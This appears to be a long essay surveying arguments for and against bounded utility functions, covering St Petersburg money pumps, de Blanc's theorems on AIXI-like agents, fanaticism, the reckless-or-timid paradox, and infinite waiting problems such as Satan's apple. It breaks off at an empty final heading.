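Suppose an agent with unbounded utility holds ticket B, which gives one play of the St Petersburg game, with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, minus a fee of 2 units. For 1 unit, a dealer offers to exchange it for ticket A, which gives a separate play of the same game with no fee. The agent agrees, because ticket A offers the same prizes at the same odds and leaves it 1 unit better off after paying the dealer.

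The dealer then plays out ticket A, which wins 64 units. The dealer offers to trade ticket B for the 64 units. Ticket B still has infinite expected utility, even after the fee, so the agent accepts. It would have accepted whatever ticket A had won, because every possible prize is finite. The agent now has ticket B again and is 1 unit poorer, and the dealer can bring out a new ticket A.

An agent that plans ahead will foresee that if it learns what ticket A has won, it will trade the prize for ticket B, which it currently considers worse than ticket A. So it will pay the dealer to keep the result secret until the second offer has expired. That stops the pump, but the agent is now paying not to learn a fact that it could use or ignore.

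Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people with St Petersburg preferences choose options that are worse by their own standards, pay to avoid information and reject expert advice. The agent in the example also rejects expert advice, because it prefers ticket A even though it knows that an expert who knew what ticket A would win would always recommend ticket B. They trace such behaviour to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends Savage's sure-thing principle to an endless list of possibilities. Under this principle, an agent that would prefer B to A whichever possibility it learned was true should prefer B to A now.

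The pump fails if utility is bounded. Suppose the agent's utility has a ceiling of 1,024, so that longer runs of tails win nothing extra. The game is worth 11 units, and ticket B is worth 9 after the fee. The agent exchanges ticket A's prize for ticket B if the prize is 2, 4 or 8, and keeps it if the prize is 16 or more. Seeing the result before deciding raises the agent's expected utility from 11 to about 15.9.

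A St Petersburg game with no ceiling is better than any of its possible payouts, so the agent is bound to be disappointed. Russell and Isaacs object to an endless series of finite utilities with nothing above them, not to infinite utilities. If some outcome were infinitely good, a gamble could have infinite value without being better than every possible outcome. But if all of an agent's outcomes have finite utility, it can avoid such a series only by having a bounded utility function.

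No real dealer could honour a St Petersburg ticket, since the dealer's wealth would limit the prizes. But the mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that one important kind of agent faces such a gamble even without a dealer, because the gamble is already present in the agent's uncertainty about the world.

### Short programs and huge prizes

De Blanc's theorems apply to agents that, like AIXI, treat the world as an unknown computer program. In the simpler version, from *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), an agent feeds a whole number into its environment and gets another back. The agent has already tried some inputs and is considering a new one. It gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen.

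The theorem makes two further assumptions. The first is that these probabilities don't shrink too fast, meaning that a computer can calculate a positive lower bound on each program's probability. Halving the probability for each extra bit of program length satisfies this condition. The second is that the size of the agent's utility always stays above some computable function that has no upper limit. Any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate satisfies this condition.

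Under these assumptions, the sum for the expected utility of the new input contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it does not converge. Bounded utilities always have a finite expected value. A computable utility function therefore gives this agent well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

A short program can produce an enormous number. A program to print 10^(10^(10^10)) might take 400 bits. If each bit halves its probability, the program's probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. But the number it prints has more than 10^(10^10) digits, so multiplying it by that probability barely shortens it. If the agent's utility is proportional to the number, this one hypothesis outweighs everything in ordinary life, and slightly longer programs outweigh it in turn.

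Penalising long programs more heavily doesn't help. We can number all the programs in a list and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. B resembles the "Busy Beaver" numbers that the mathematician Tibor Radó studied in 1962. Suppose some computable rule F always gave a larger number than B. We could then write a program that finds its own position in the list, n, and outputs F(n). But this program is one of the first n, so B(n) must be at least F(n), which is a contradiction. No computable rule can exceed B for ever. The penalty on programs follows a computable rule, so B matches or exceeds it infinitely often, and each time some hypothesis has a payoff that, multiplied by its probability, is at least 1.

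In 2009 de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole endless sequence of its perceptions. If a computer can confirm ever higher levels of utility from finite stretches of that sequence, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If it can also confirm ever lower levels, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. More experience doesn't solve the problem, because however much the agent has seen, some short programs reproduce all of it and then deliver a vast reward, and the evidence gives no reason to lower their probability.

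Comparing policies one world at a time doesn't solve the problem. The programs in de Blanc's proof cancel out, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. But other short programs give a vast reward for one action and nothing for another, and others do the opposite, so the differences between policies don't add up to a definite number either.

De Blanc also lists ways to avoid the 2009 theorem's conclusion. He questions defining utility over perceptions, because that is like saying people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. The theorem wouldn't cover a utility function defined over the world itself, though a similar argument might still apply. The utility function could also be one that no computer can calculate. For example, if utility equals the length of the shortest program that would generate the agent's perceptions,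 it is unbounded but has a finite expected value, because a short program can't produce perceptions with high utility. The agent could also rule out some computable worlds in advance. De Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

### A finite world

One possible reply is that the real world supplies the bound. Physics may limit how much information a given volume of space can hold, and we may be able to reach only a limited part of the universe. If so, there are finitely many possible futures. Even someone who values every additional happy life equally would then have bounded utility in fact, and none of the proofs would apply.

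This would work if we knew how large the world was. But expected utility depends on what the agent believes, and an agent can be certain that the world is finite while its expected size is infinite. Suppose the agent believes that the greatest number of happy lives the future can hold is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The number is finite in every case, but its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St Petersburg game.

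Nobody believes in exactly that distribution, but even a small chance of it makes the expected limit infinite. Suppose an agent is 99.9999% sure that the future can't hold more than 10⁵⁰ lives, and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to a theory on which the limit follows the St Petersburg pattern. The expected limit is still infinite, because a millionth of infinity is infinite. Evidence that reduced the doubt to one in a trillion wouldn't change this. To get a finite expectation, the agent would have to give the second theory zero probability.

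The expected value stays finite if larger worlds become unlikely fast enough. For instance, if the limit is 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ, its expected value is only 4. But the agent has to be certain that the probabilities fall fast enough, since any positive probability of a St Petersburg pattern makes the total infinite. De Blanc's theorems show that an agent that gives some chance to every computable world can't have that certainty.

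A known physical limit would remove the contradictions, but it wouldn't answer Aumann's objection. If the future can hold 10⁵⁰ happy lives and each counts equally, an agent would give up one certain happy life for a 1 in 10⁴⁹ chance of creating all 10⁵⁰, because the gamble yields ten lives on average. An agent whose utility for n happy lives is n/(n+1) would refuse. One life already gives it a utility of 1/2, and a gamble with less than an even chance of success can't match that, however many lives it offers. Its expected utility also can't exceed 1, so it can compare its options without knowing how large the world is.

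## The case for keeping unbounded utility

Defenders of unbounded utility usually start from a view about what is valuable. If a happy life is good, a second one elsewhere seems just as good, and it is hard to see why the trillionth should count for less. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, points out that utility can be unbounded even if lives don't all count equally. If utility grew with the square root of the number of happy lives, a hundred times as many lives would be worth only ten times as much, but utility would still have no ceiling. When such a view conflicts with an axiom of decision theory, its defenders take the conflict as a reason to re-examine the axiom.

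### Restricting the gambles

The contradictions in the impossibility proofs come from gambles that have infinitely many possible outcomes and an infinite or undefined expected utility. One defence of unbounded utility is to keep the utility function and exclude those gambles.

A mixture is a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles, as when a coin toss decides which of two lottery tickets you get. Mixing three tickets with ten possible prizes each gives a gamble with at most thirty prizes. In general, mixing finitely many gambles that each have finitely many prizes gives another gamble with finitely many prizes, so the set of these gambles is closed under finite mixtures. The St Petersburg game is not in this set, because it is a mixture of infinitely many sure prizes.

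The set can also include gambles with infinitely many outcomes, as long as their expected utility is finite. It is still closed under finite mixtures, because the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of finite numbers. A gamble also stays in the set when the agent updates on new evidence. Suppose utilities are never negative, the agent's expected utility is 10, and it then learns something it had given a 1 in 100 chance. Its new expected utility can't exceed 1,000, because otherwise that possibility alone would have raised its earlier expected utility above 10.

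The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* amends Savage's axioms along these lines. The amended axioms allow unbounded utility but admit the St Petersburg game only as one of their "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians treat a function whose integral is infinite.

It is hard to justify starting inside the set. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers a St Petersburg game is a liar, because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. Goodsell replies that the agent only has to think the dealer might pay. Suppose the chance that the dealer pays a prize of 2ⁿ is 1/n. The game's expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is still infinite. If the chance is 1/n², the total is about 1.64. The expected utility is finite only if the agent's trust falls fast enough as the prizes grow, and nothing in decision theory guarantees that it will.

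Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that we face such gambles even when no dealer offers them. In Wilkinson's model, life spreads through space in clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from one another. Each cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found a new one. The total value of the future is proportional to the total number of years the clusters last, and those years may be good or bad on average. Enormous futures are then likely enough that the good ones add an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones subtract an infinite amount, which leaves it undefined. Wilkinson admits that the model is speculative. But if an agent adds up value across all lives and gives the model any probability above zero, the expected value of every option is undefined, and the agent can't rank any two options, even as equally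 good.

Martin Smith and Frank Hong try to exclude these gambles by appealing to knowledge. They hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that an agent always knows some limit to what it could win or lose. On this view, you know that a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, so a run of 100 or more heads has probability 0. Goodsell objects that seeing tails on the third toss would make you more certain that the run won't happen, which would be impossible if you were already fully certain.

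A designer could build the restriction into an agent, for example by having it consider only a finite list of possibilities, each with a finite payoff. Its expected utilities would always be finite, but they would depend on where the list stopped. An agent that considers runs of up to 40 tosses values the St Petersburg game at 40, and raising the limit to 80 tosses raises that value to 80.

Another method is to reduce the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the payoff it predicts. This can make the sums converge, but it also makes the agent very hard to persuade. To take seriously a theory that predicts a payoff of 10^(10^10), the agent would need evidence about as strong as a correct forecast of 33 billion coin tosses in a row. A real agent could therefore keep to a restricted set of gambles, but either an arbitrary limit would largely determine its choices or it would dismiss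 evidence that anyone else would call overwhelming.

### Comparing gambles that have no finite value

Other defenders let the troublesome gambles in and look for a better way to compare them. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, sets out and extends, averages the difference between two options instead of subtracting one average from another. Colyvan's "Petrograd" game pays 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game for every possible run of tosses. The standard theory can't separate the two games, but the difference is 1 in every case, and its average is

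1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 + … = 1

Petrograd is therefore better by exactly 1 unit, as common sense suggests.

Taking differences doesn't help when the alternative is not to play. In the Pasadena game, the player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 if that takes one toss, loses 2 if it takes two, wins 8/3 if it takes three, loses 4 if it takes four, and so on. The contributions to the expected value are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in this order, they come to about 0.69. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) show in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* that adding the same terms with two gains before each loss gives about 1.04. The game has no expected value, because nothing in the standard theory favours one order over another.

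Kenny Easwaran proposed a solution in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008). If someone plays the Pasadena game many times, the average result per play will very probably be close to 0.69, and enough plays make this as close to certain as we like. Easwaran calls this number the game's weak expectation. It is "weak" because, in an endless series of plays, rare, huge prizes and losses keep pushing the average away from it. Over enough plays, a player who pays 0.70 per play will almost certainly lose money, and one who pays 0.68 will almost certainly gain.

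But an agent that plays once doesn't get the long-run average. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2018) finds that putting any value on a game with an undefined expectation exposes an agent to a series of bets it is sure to lose. McCutcheon prefers a variant of Colyvan's theory, but shows that agents who follow it also become inconsistent over time if they actually face a gamble with infinite expectation.

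Neither Colyvan's method nor Easwaran's can handle all the choices in Wilkinson's model of the future. Wilkinson instead ignores an equal share of the probability at the best and worst ends, averages what is left, and then lets the ignored share shrink towards zero. If every good outcome is exactly as likely as an equally bad one, the future gets a value of 0. This method breaks the Independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change their ranking. It also implies that, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the chance that humanity survives is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now.

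Goodsell uses a puzzle about two games played on the same series of coin tosses to look for a set of basic principles that unbounded utility can satisfy. The full game is the ordinary St Petersburg game, and the delayed game is the same except that it ignores the first toss. Both offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. Suppose the delayed game has paid 8. The full game has then paid either 2 or 16, depending on the first toss, for an average of 9. Whatever the delayed game pays, the full game is worth 1 unit more on average, so the full game seems better after all.

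Goodsell concludes that the games are equally good and rejects the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Russell and Isaacs defend that principle, which implies that the full game is better. Goodsell keeps the ordinary sure-thing principle, which covers finitely many possibilities, assumes that any two options are comparable, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. *Decision theory unbound* (2024), a published version of the argument, presents this result as evidence that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

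Goodsell's theory is consistent, but an agent that follows it is still vulnerable to the money pump. Such an agent would pay not to learn what its ticket had won, and Goodsell has to accept that this can be rational.

The theory also leaves many gambles without a definite rank. Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) explores extra principles that would fill some of these gaps. One is that if we turn every gain into an equal loss and every loss into an equal gain, the ranking of options should reverse. In some games, you are as likely to win any given amount as to lose it. Reversing such a game leaves its odds unchanged, so it can't be better than nothing without also being worse than nothing. It must therefore be worth exactly 0, which is also the value Wilkinson's method gives.

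### What a ceiling costs

Defenders also argue that bounded utility leads to bad choices. Suppose an agent's utility for n good lives is U(n) = 1 − 1/n², with U(0) = 0. (The formula gives one life a utility of 0, which a small adjustment would fix.) Ten good lives for certain have a utility of 0.99. A 90% chance of an astronomically large number of good lives, with a 10% chance of none, has an expected utility of about 0.9, so the agent prefers the ten lives. It would reduce a vast population to ten people if that were the only way to avoid a 10% risk of everyone dying.

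The agent becomes more cautious as the number of guaranteed lives rises. It would give up ten certain lives only for a better than 99% chance of more. It would need a better than 99.99% chance to give up a hundred, and a better than 999,999,999,999 in a trillion chance to give up a million.

Goodsell uses an example from the philosopher Vann McGee to show that the problem doesn't depend on this formula. Suppose utility has a ceiling of 1 and a million happy lives give 0.999999. A fair coin will decide whether the world has one inhabitant (heads) or 100 million (tails). We can arrange either for the single inhabitant to get an extra chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or for all 100 million people to live happily if it lands tails. Without the second arrangement, 99 million of the 100 million would die painlessly as babies. Saving them adds less than 0.000001 to utility. If the chocolate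 bar adds more than that to a world with one inhabitant, the agent chooses the chocolate.

A floor on utility causes a similar problem. Suppose n miserable lives have a utility of −n/(n+100). The certainty of ten thousand miserable lives then has a utility of about −0.99. A gamble with a 95% chance of a trillion miserable lives and a 5% chance of none has an expected utility of about −0.95, so the agent would choose the gamble.

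### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that giving up expected utility doesn't remove the difficulty. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the holder dies that night with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

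Beckstead and Thomas prove that every agent must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless agents will give up any certain payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite payoff. Timid agents will at some point refuse a slight fall in the probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes in return, and this is true however small a fall must be to count as slight. Non-transitive agents can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. This is because an agent that isn't timid will accept each slight fall in probability if the payoff grows enough, and enough of these falls bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the agent's preferences are also transitive, it must prefer the last gamble to the certain payoff it started with, which makes it reckless.

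For an agent that maximises expected utility, recklessness means having no ceiling and timidity means having one. If the utility of y years is y/(y+100), the devil's offers look like this:

| Years | Chance | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9091 | 0.9064 |
| 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9901 | 0.9861 |
| 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9999 | 0.9939 |

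The agent stops at 100,000 years, with a 99.5% chance of getting them. An agent whose utility is the number of years takes every trade. Restricting the gambles doesn't help it, because each ticket has only two possible outcomes.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for accepting the reckless option in ethics. Fanaticism here means preferring a tiny probability of a large enough value to a guarantee of a modest one. Harris's *Summary* illustrates this with a donor who can either give £1,500 for mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, or support a project to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value is very high, so a fanatic supports it.

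Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse. Someone who isn't a fanatic must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either treat gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Suppose, for example, that the utility of n lives is n/(n+100). The agent prefers a 90% chance of 100 lives to ten for certain, but if both options offer a thousand times as many lives, it prefers the sure thing.

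Wilkinson also objects that a non-fanatic's choices can depend on events in ancient Egypt. Suppose the agent with utility n/(n+100) can create 100 happy lives for certain or take a 60% chance of creating 300. If nobody else ever lives, the sure option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.45. If 10,000 Egyptians lived happily long ago, the sure option adds about 0.00010 and the gamble about 0.00017, so the agent gambles. It would need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before it could choose.

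Some bounded functions avoid the problem in this example. Under CARA, adding the same number of lives to every outcome shrinks the differences between options by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But Beckstead and Thomas describe a harder case, in which lives in another galaxy exist only if some event occurs, and the agent's best option produces its benefit only if the same event occurs. Every timid agent will then sometimes reject a far larger and far more probable benefit because of lives it can't affect.

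Timid agents may also pursue long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. A government with bounded utility might pass up a benefit to everyone alive to help a few people in the unlikely event that the historians are wrong. This is because utility is already near its ceiling if the past was good, so even a benefit to everyone adds almost nothing, while a terrible past would leave room for improvement.

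Recklessness causes problems beyond those in the impossibility proofs. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent that prefers infinite payoffs to finite ones will, under weak assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. A reckless civilisation might use nearly all its resources to look for an infinite payoff instead of building a utopia, even after becoming almost sure that no infinite payoff exists.

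Uncertainty about ethics could make even a cautious person reckless. Suppose someone gives 99% weight to a theory on which n lives are worth n/(n+1), and 1% to a theory on which they are worth n. If they combine the theories as expected utility theory recommends, their utility is 0.99n/(n+1) + 0.01n, which is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas note that we could avoid this by acting only on the theory we find most probable, and that expected utility may be the wrong way to handle moral uncertainty.

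### How supporters of a ceiling reply

Supporters of a ceiling can deny that it makes later lives less valuable. Utility guides choices between gambles and need not match how good the outcomes are. Someone can believe that a trillion happy lives are a trillion times as good as one and still refuse to risk one certain life for a tiny chance of a trillion. On this view, the ceiling reflects caution about risk. The agent then need not think 99 million lives are trivial, but it still chooses the chocolate bar.

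They can also say that the example with ten lives uses a bad formula. If the utility of n lives is n/(n + 10¹⁰), ten lives are worth only about a billionth, and the agent takes the 90% chance of an astronomical number. But no choice of scale removes both the excessive caution and the willingness to gamble on tiny chances. With this formula, an agent that is sure of a trillion lives has a utility of about 0.99 and again refuses the 90% chance. Raising the scale also weakens Aumann's argument for a ceiling, because the agent would now give up one certain life for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁰ lives.

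Supporters of bounded utility have to accept timidity. At some point their agent will refuse the devil's next trade, and lives it can't affect will sometimes change its choices. They can reply that these are odd judgements about value, whereas unbounded utility makes an agent violate its own standards of rationality. An agent with bounded utility also avoids another of Wilkinson's objections, that non-fanatics often fail to rank options as they know they would if they learned more. The expected utility it gives an option now is always the average of what it would give that option after learning more, while Goodsell's agent can know that any news would change its mind.

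Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the choice between bounded and unbounded utility. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can then do without it, as they have for most of history. That may be good advice for a person, but it doesn't help anyone designing an agent that has to choose by a fixed rule.

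The dispute is mainly about which to give up when a principle of rational choice conflicts with a judgement about value. Russell and Isaacs find it hard to believe that a rational agent could prefer one option while knowing that any further information would make it prefer another. Goodsell finds it harder to believe that a chocolate bar could matter more than 99 million lives. It also matters whether an agent may give zero probability to futures like Wilkinson's. An agent that can do so can keep unbounded utility without contradiction, though it will still be reckless.

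The argument for unbounded utility is strongest for moral value, though Beckstead and Thomas allow that even the value of extra years in one person's life might have a limit. The argument is much weaker for a goal such as making paperclips. A designer who caps a paperclip machine's utility doesn't have to claim that the millionth paperclip is worth less than the first, because nobody thinks paperclips have moral value.

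## When every option can be bettered

Capping a machine's utility keeps its expected utilities finite, but the machine may still have no best option. If there is always a better option, a machine that keeps waiting for one can end up with nothing.

### A reward for waiting

In a simple example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can either wait or act at every step. If it first acts at step t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t and nothing after that. The reward is 0 for acting at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.999 at step 1,000. There is no discounting, so a late reward counts as much as an early one.

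However long the agent has already waited, acting at the next step pays more than acting now. An agent that reasons this way at every step never acts and gets 0, like Hutter's agent that works for ever and never takes its holiday. All the possible rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their supremum is 1, but no policy achieves it. (A policy is a complete plan for what to do at each step, whatever has happened so far.)

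Acting at random doesn't produce a best policy either. An agent that acts with probability 1% at each step gets about 0.953 on average. Lowering the probability to 0.1% raises the average to about 0.993, and any further reduction raises it again unless the probability reaches 0, in which case the agent gets nothing.

### What guarantees a best policy

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent planning over an endless future, such as AIXI, has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous and it has only finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step.

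A utility function is continuous if we can estimate the utility of any endless history as closely as we like from enough of its first steps. Discounting makes a sum of bounded rewards continuous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.98, everything that happens after step 500 can change the return by only about 0.002. Utility in the waiting game is not continuous. An agent that has waited for a million steps will get almost 1 if it acts next and 0 if it never acts, so we learn almost nothing about its final reward from those million steps.

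The second condition makes the set of policies compact. To see how this helps, we can start with an infinite list of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list share the same one, and we keep only those. Infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on what to do at the second step after each possible percept, so we keep only those, and so on. The choices we keep make up a limit policy, and for any number of steps, some policies far down the list agree with it for that long. If utility is continuous, the limit policy's expected utility is the limit of theirs, which is the supremum, so the limit policy is optimal.

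In the waiting game, the list could be "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on. The limit policy is never to act. The rewards of the listed policies approach 1, but the limit policy gets 0. Bartha, Barker and Hajek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of drop a discontinuity at infinity.

There can also be no best policy if utility is continuous but the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number n at the first step and immediately gets 1 − 1/n. Utility is continuous because nothing after the first step matters, but a larger number always gets more. If the agent instead types the number on a keypad with ten digits and an "enter" key, it has finitely many actions, but it can keep typing digits for ever, which recreates the waiting game.

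The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of an endless series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. His utility isn't continuous, since no finite number of answers settles whether he wins. Always saying "1" is still a best policy. But no single answer affects the result, so if Fred considers his answers one at a time, he has no reason to prefer "1" on any occasion.

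### Discounting the waiting game

Now suppose the agent multiplies a reward at step t by 0.98ᵗ. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 is worthwhile if

γ(1 − 1/(t + 1)) > 1 − 1/t

Multiplying both sides by t(t + 1) gives γt² > t² − 1, so the agent should wait only while t² is less than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98, this limit is 50. Since 7² is 49 and 8² is 64, the agent should wait at step 7 and act at step 8, and it will have no reason to change this plan when step 8 arrives. Acting at step 8 gives a reward of 7/8, with a discounted value of about 0.744.

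The same calculation applies to an agent that doesn't discount but has a 2% chance of breaking down at each step before it collects its reward. Acting at step 8 is that agent's best response to the risk.

Without a risk of this kind, discounting can misrepresent what the designer wants. A designer who doesn't care when the reward arrives loses out if the agent takes 0.875 at step 8 when it could have had 0.999 at step 1,000. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the agent wait until step 32, for a reward of about 0.969, but every γ below 1 limits how long the agent will wait. Liu and Koenig (2012) point out in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* that discounting models interest on investments, which often doesn't exist for things like human life. They add that discounting makes optimal policies very difficult to find for agents that care about risk.

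### Wine and apples

The philosopher John Pollock raised the problem of endless waiting in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Most fine wine eventually goes bad, but Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that improves for ever, so that on any given day it would be better to wait, and asked when we should drink it.

A ceiling on the wine's quality gives a drinker a best date to open it only if they discount future pleasure, because then the yearly improvement eventually becomes too small to be worth the delay. Without a ceiling, even a drinker who discounts may have no best date. If the pleasure of drinking the wine grows by 3% a year for ever and the discount factor γ is 0.98, each year's wait multiplies its discounted value by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009, so waiting another year is always better.

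Waiting can also leave an agent worse off than if it had never started. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for every day he first spends in Hell. Each evening God repeats the offer, and the man accepts because Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. He spends eternity in Hell, earning more and more days in Heaven that he never takes.

Their best-known case is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the first piece half the apple, worth 1/2 to Eve, the second a quarter, worth 1/4, and so on. Leaving the Garden is worth −10 to her.

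Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she gains by taking the first. If she takes only finitely many others, taking the first won't make her leave the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and still gains from the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece. But taking them all gives her 1 − 10 = −9, and she could have had 0 by taking none. Taking the first n pieces gives her 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so she can get as close to 1 as she likes but can't reach it.

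If Eve has to decide on all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why by comparing her decision with choosing an outfit. Suppose your green trousers go better with everything you own than your other trousers do. If you have finitely many outfits, one of them is the best, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. Eve has no best selection of pieces, so she can't conclude that she should take them all just because each piece would improve her selection.

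Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she decides on each one separately and is sure that no decision will affect the later ones. They compare her to an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The same is true of every other adviser, so Eve loses the Garden even though each decision was correct.

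### Settling for nearly the best

One answer is to accept any option close enough to the supremum. An option is ε-optimal if its expected utility is within ε (epsilon), a small positive number, of the supremum. If the supremum is finite, such an option always exists, because if every option fell short by more than ε, a smaller number would be the supremum. With ε = 0.01, an agent in the waiting game can act at step 100 or later.

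Meacham adopts a rule of this kind, allowing any act within 1/10ⁿ of the supremum "for some large n". But the agent's preferences don't determine n. A tolerance of 0.01 lets it act at step 100, while a tolerance of 0.001 makes it wait until step 1,000, and the two are equally consistent with wanting as much reward as possible.

A utility scale has no natural unit, so the size of the tolerance also means nothing until someone fixes the scale. Setting ε to 1% of the distance between the best and worst possible utilities solves this, but it makes the tolerance depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Eve's utilities range from −10 to 1, so the tolerance is 0.11 and she has to take a good deal of the apple, for instance the first four pieces. If leaving the Garden lowered her utility by 1,000 instead of 10, the tolerance would be about 10 and taking none of the apple would be acceptable, even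 though the apple would be just as good.

The rule has a more serious problem if the agent applies it one step at a time. At step 100 of the waiting game, acting is ε-optimal, but so is waiting, because the agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by acting later. The same is true at every later step, so the agent can wait for ever without breaking the rule. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) makes this point about a choice between producing n units of value now and postponing to produce more. It suggests judging whole strategies instead of single acts. "Act at step 100" is then acceptable, but "always wait" is not, because it gets 0.

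### Binding oneself to a plan

Choosing a whole strategy helps only if the agent then follows it. Suppose Eve decides to take the first million pieces and stop. When Satan offers the next piece, taking it would still make her better off, so she has a reason to abandon the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she needs the power to bind herself, so that her decision now settles what she does later. They don't think an agent is irrational for lacking this power, but an agent without it may lose everything.

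The binding has to be very reliable. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues consider an Eve who has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece despite her resolution. If these chances are independent, she is certain to take infinitely many pieces, because she has infinitely many opportunities to slip. She would avoid this if the chance halved with each piece. In the waiting game, slips do little harm, because an agent that fails to act at step 100 can act at step 101 for a slightly larger reward.

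Meacham distinguishes two kinds of binding. An agent may have an extra option that takes it straight to the result of a plan, or the willpower to carry out whatever it has planned. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because it could only keep to plans that the theory would recommend at each step anyway. Such an agent needs the extra option, such as a timer that acts at step 100 and can't be reset.

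Meacham also rejects the idea that decision theory is blameless whenever binding would have prevented a disaster. He argues that this excuse resembles an earlier one about mixed acts, in which an agent leaves its choice to chance, and fails for similar reasons. A designer need not settle who or what is to blame. But even an agent that can bind itself perfectly has no best plan. Stopping after a million pieces is worse than stopping after a million and one, so Eve still needs some way to pick a number.

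### Doing without a best option

Perhaps reason doesn't require anyone to choose the best option. The philosopher Michael Slote argues in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that a rational person may turn down the best available option for one that is good enough. His view covers cases where a best option exists, but it is easier to accept when there isn't one, because if reason required choosing the best, every choice would then be irrational, even a very good one.

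Arntzenius and colleagues instead suggest that we rank the options and stop asking which one is rational. If God offers you any finite lifespan you like, asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. If your utility has an upper limit, they think you can also follow the vague advice to pick a large number of years, because a large enough number brings you very close to the limit. If every extra year is worth as much as the last, that advice fails unless you set an arbitrary standard for what counts as large.

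A ranking doesn't settle what makes the agent choose one lifespan over another. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this puzzle is familiar from Buridan's ass, the donkey with no reason to prefer either of two equally good bales of hay. The donkey can toss a coin, but an ordinary lottery can't give each of infinitely many lifespans the same chance. The chances have to add up to 1, and they would add up to 0 if each were 0, or to infinity if each were the same positive number. Any lottery the agent uses will therefore favour some lifespans, and someone has to decide which.

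### Finite machines

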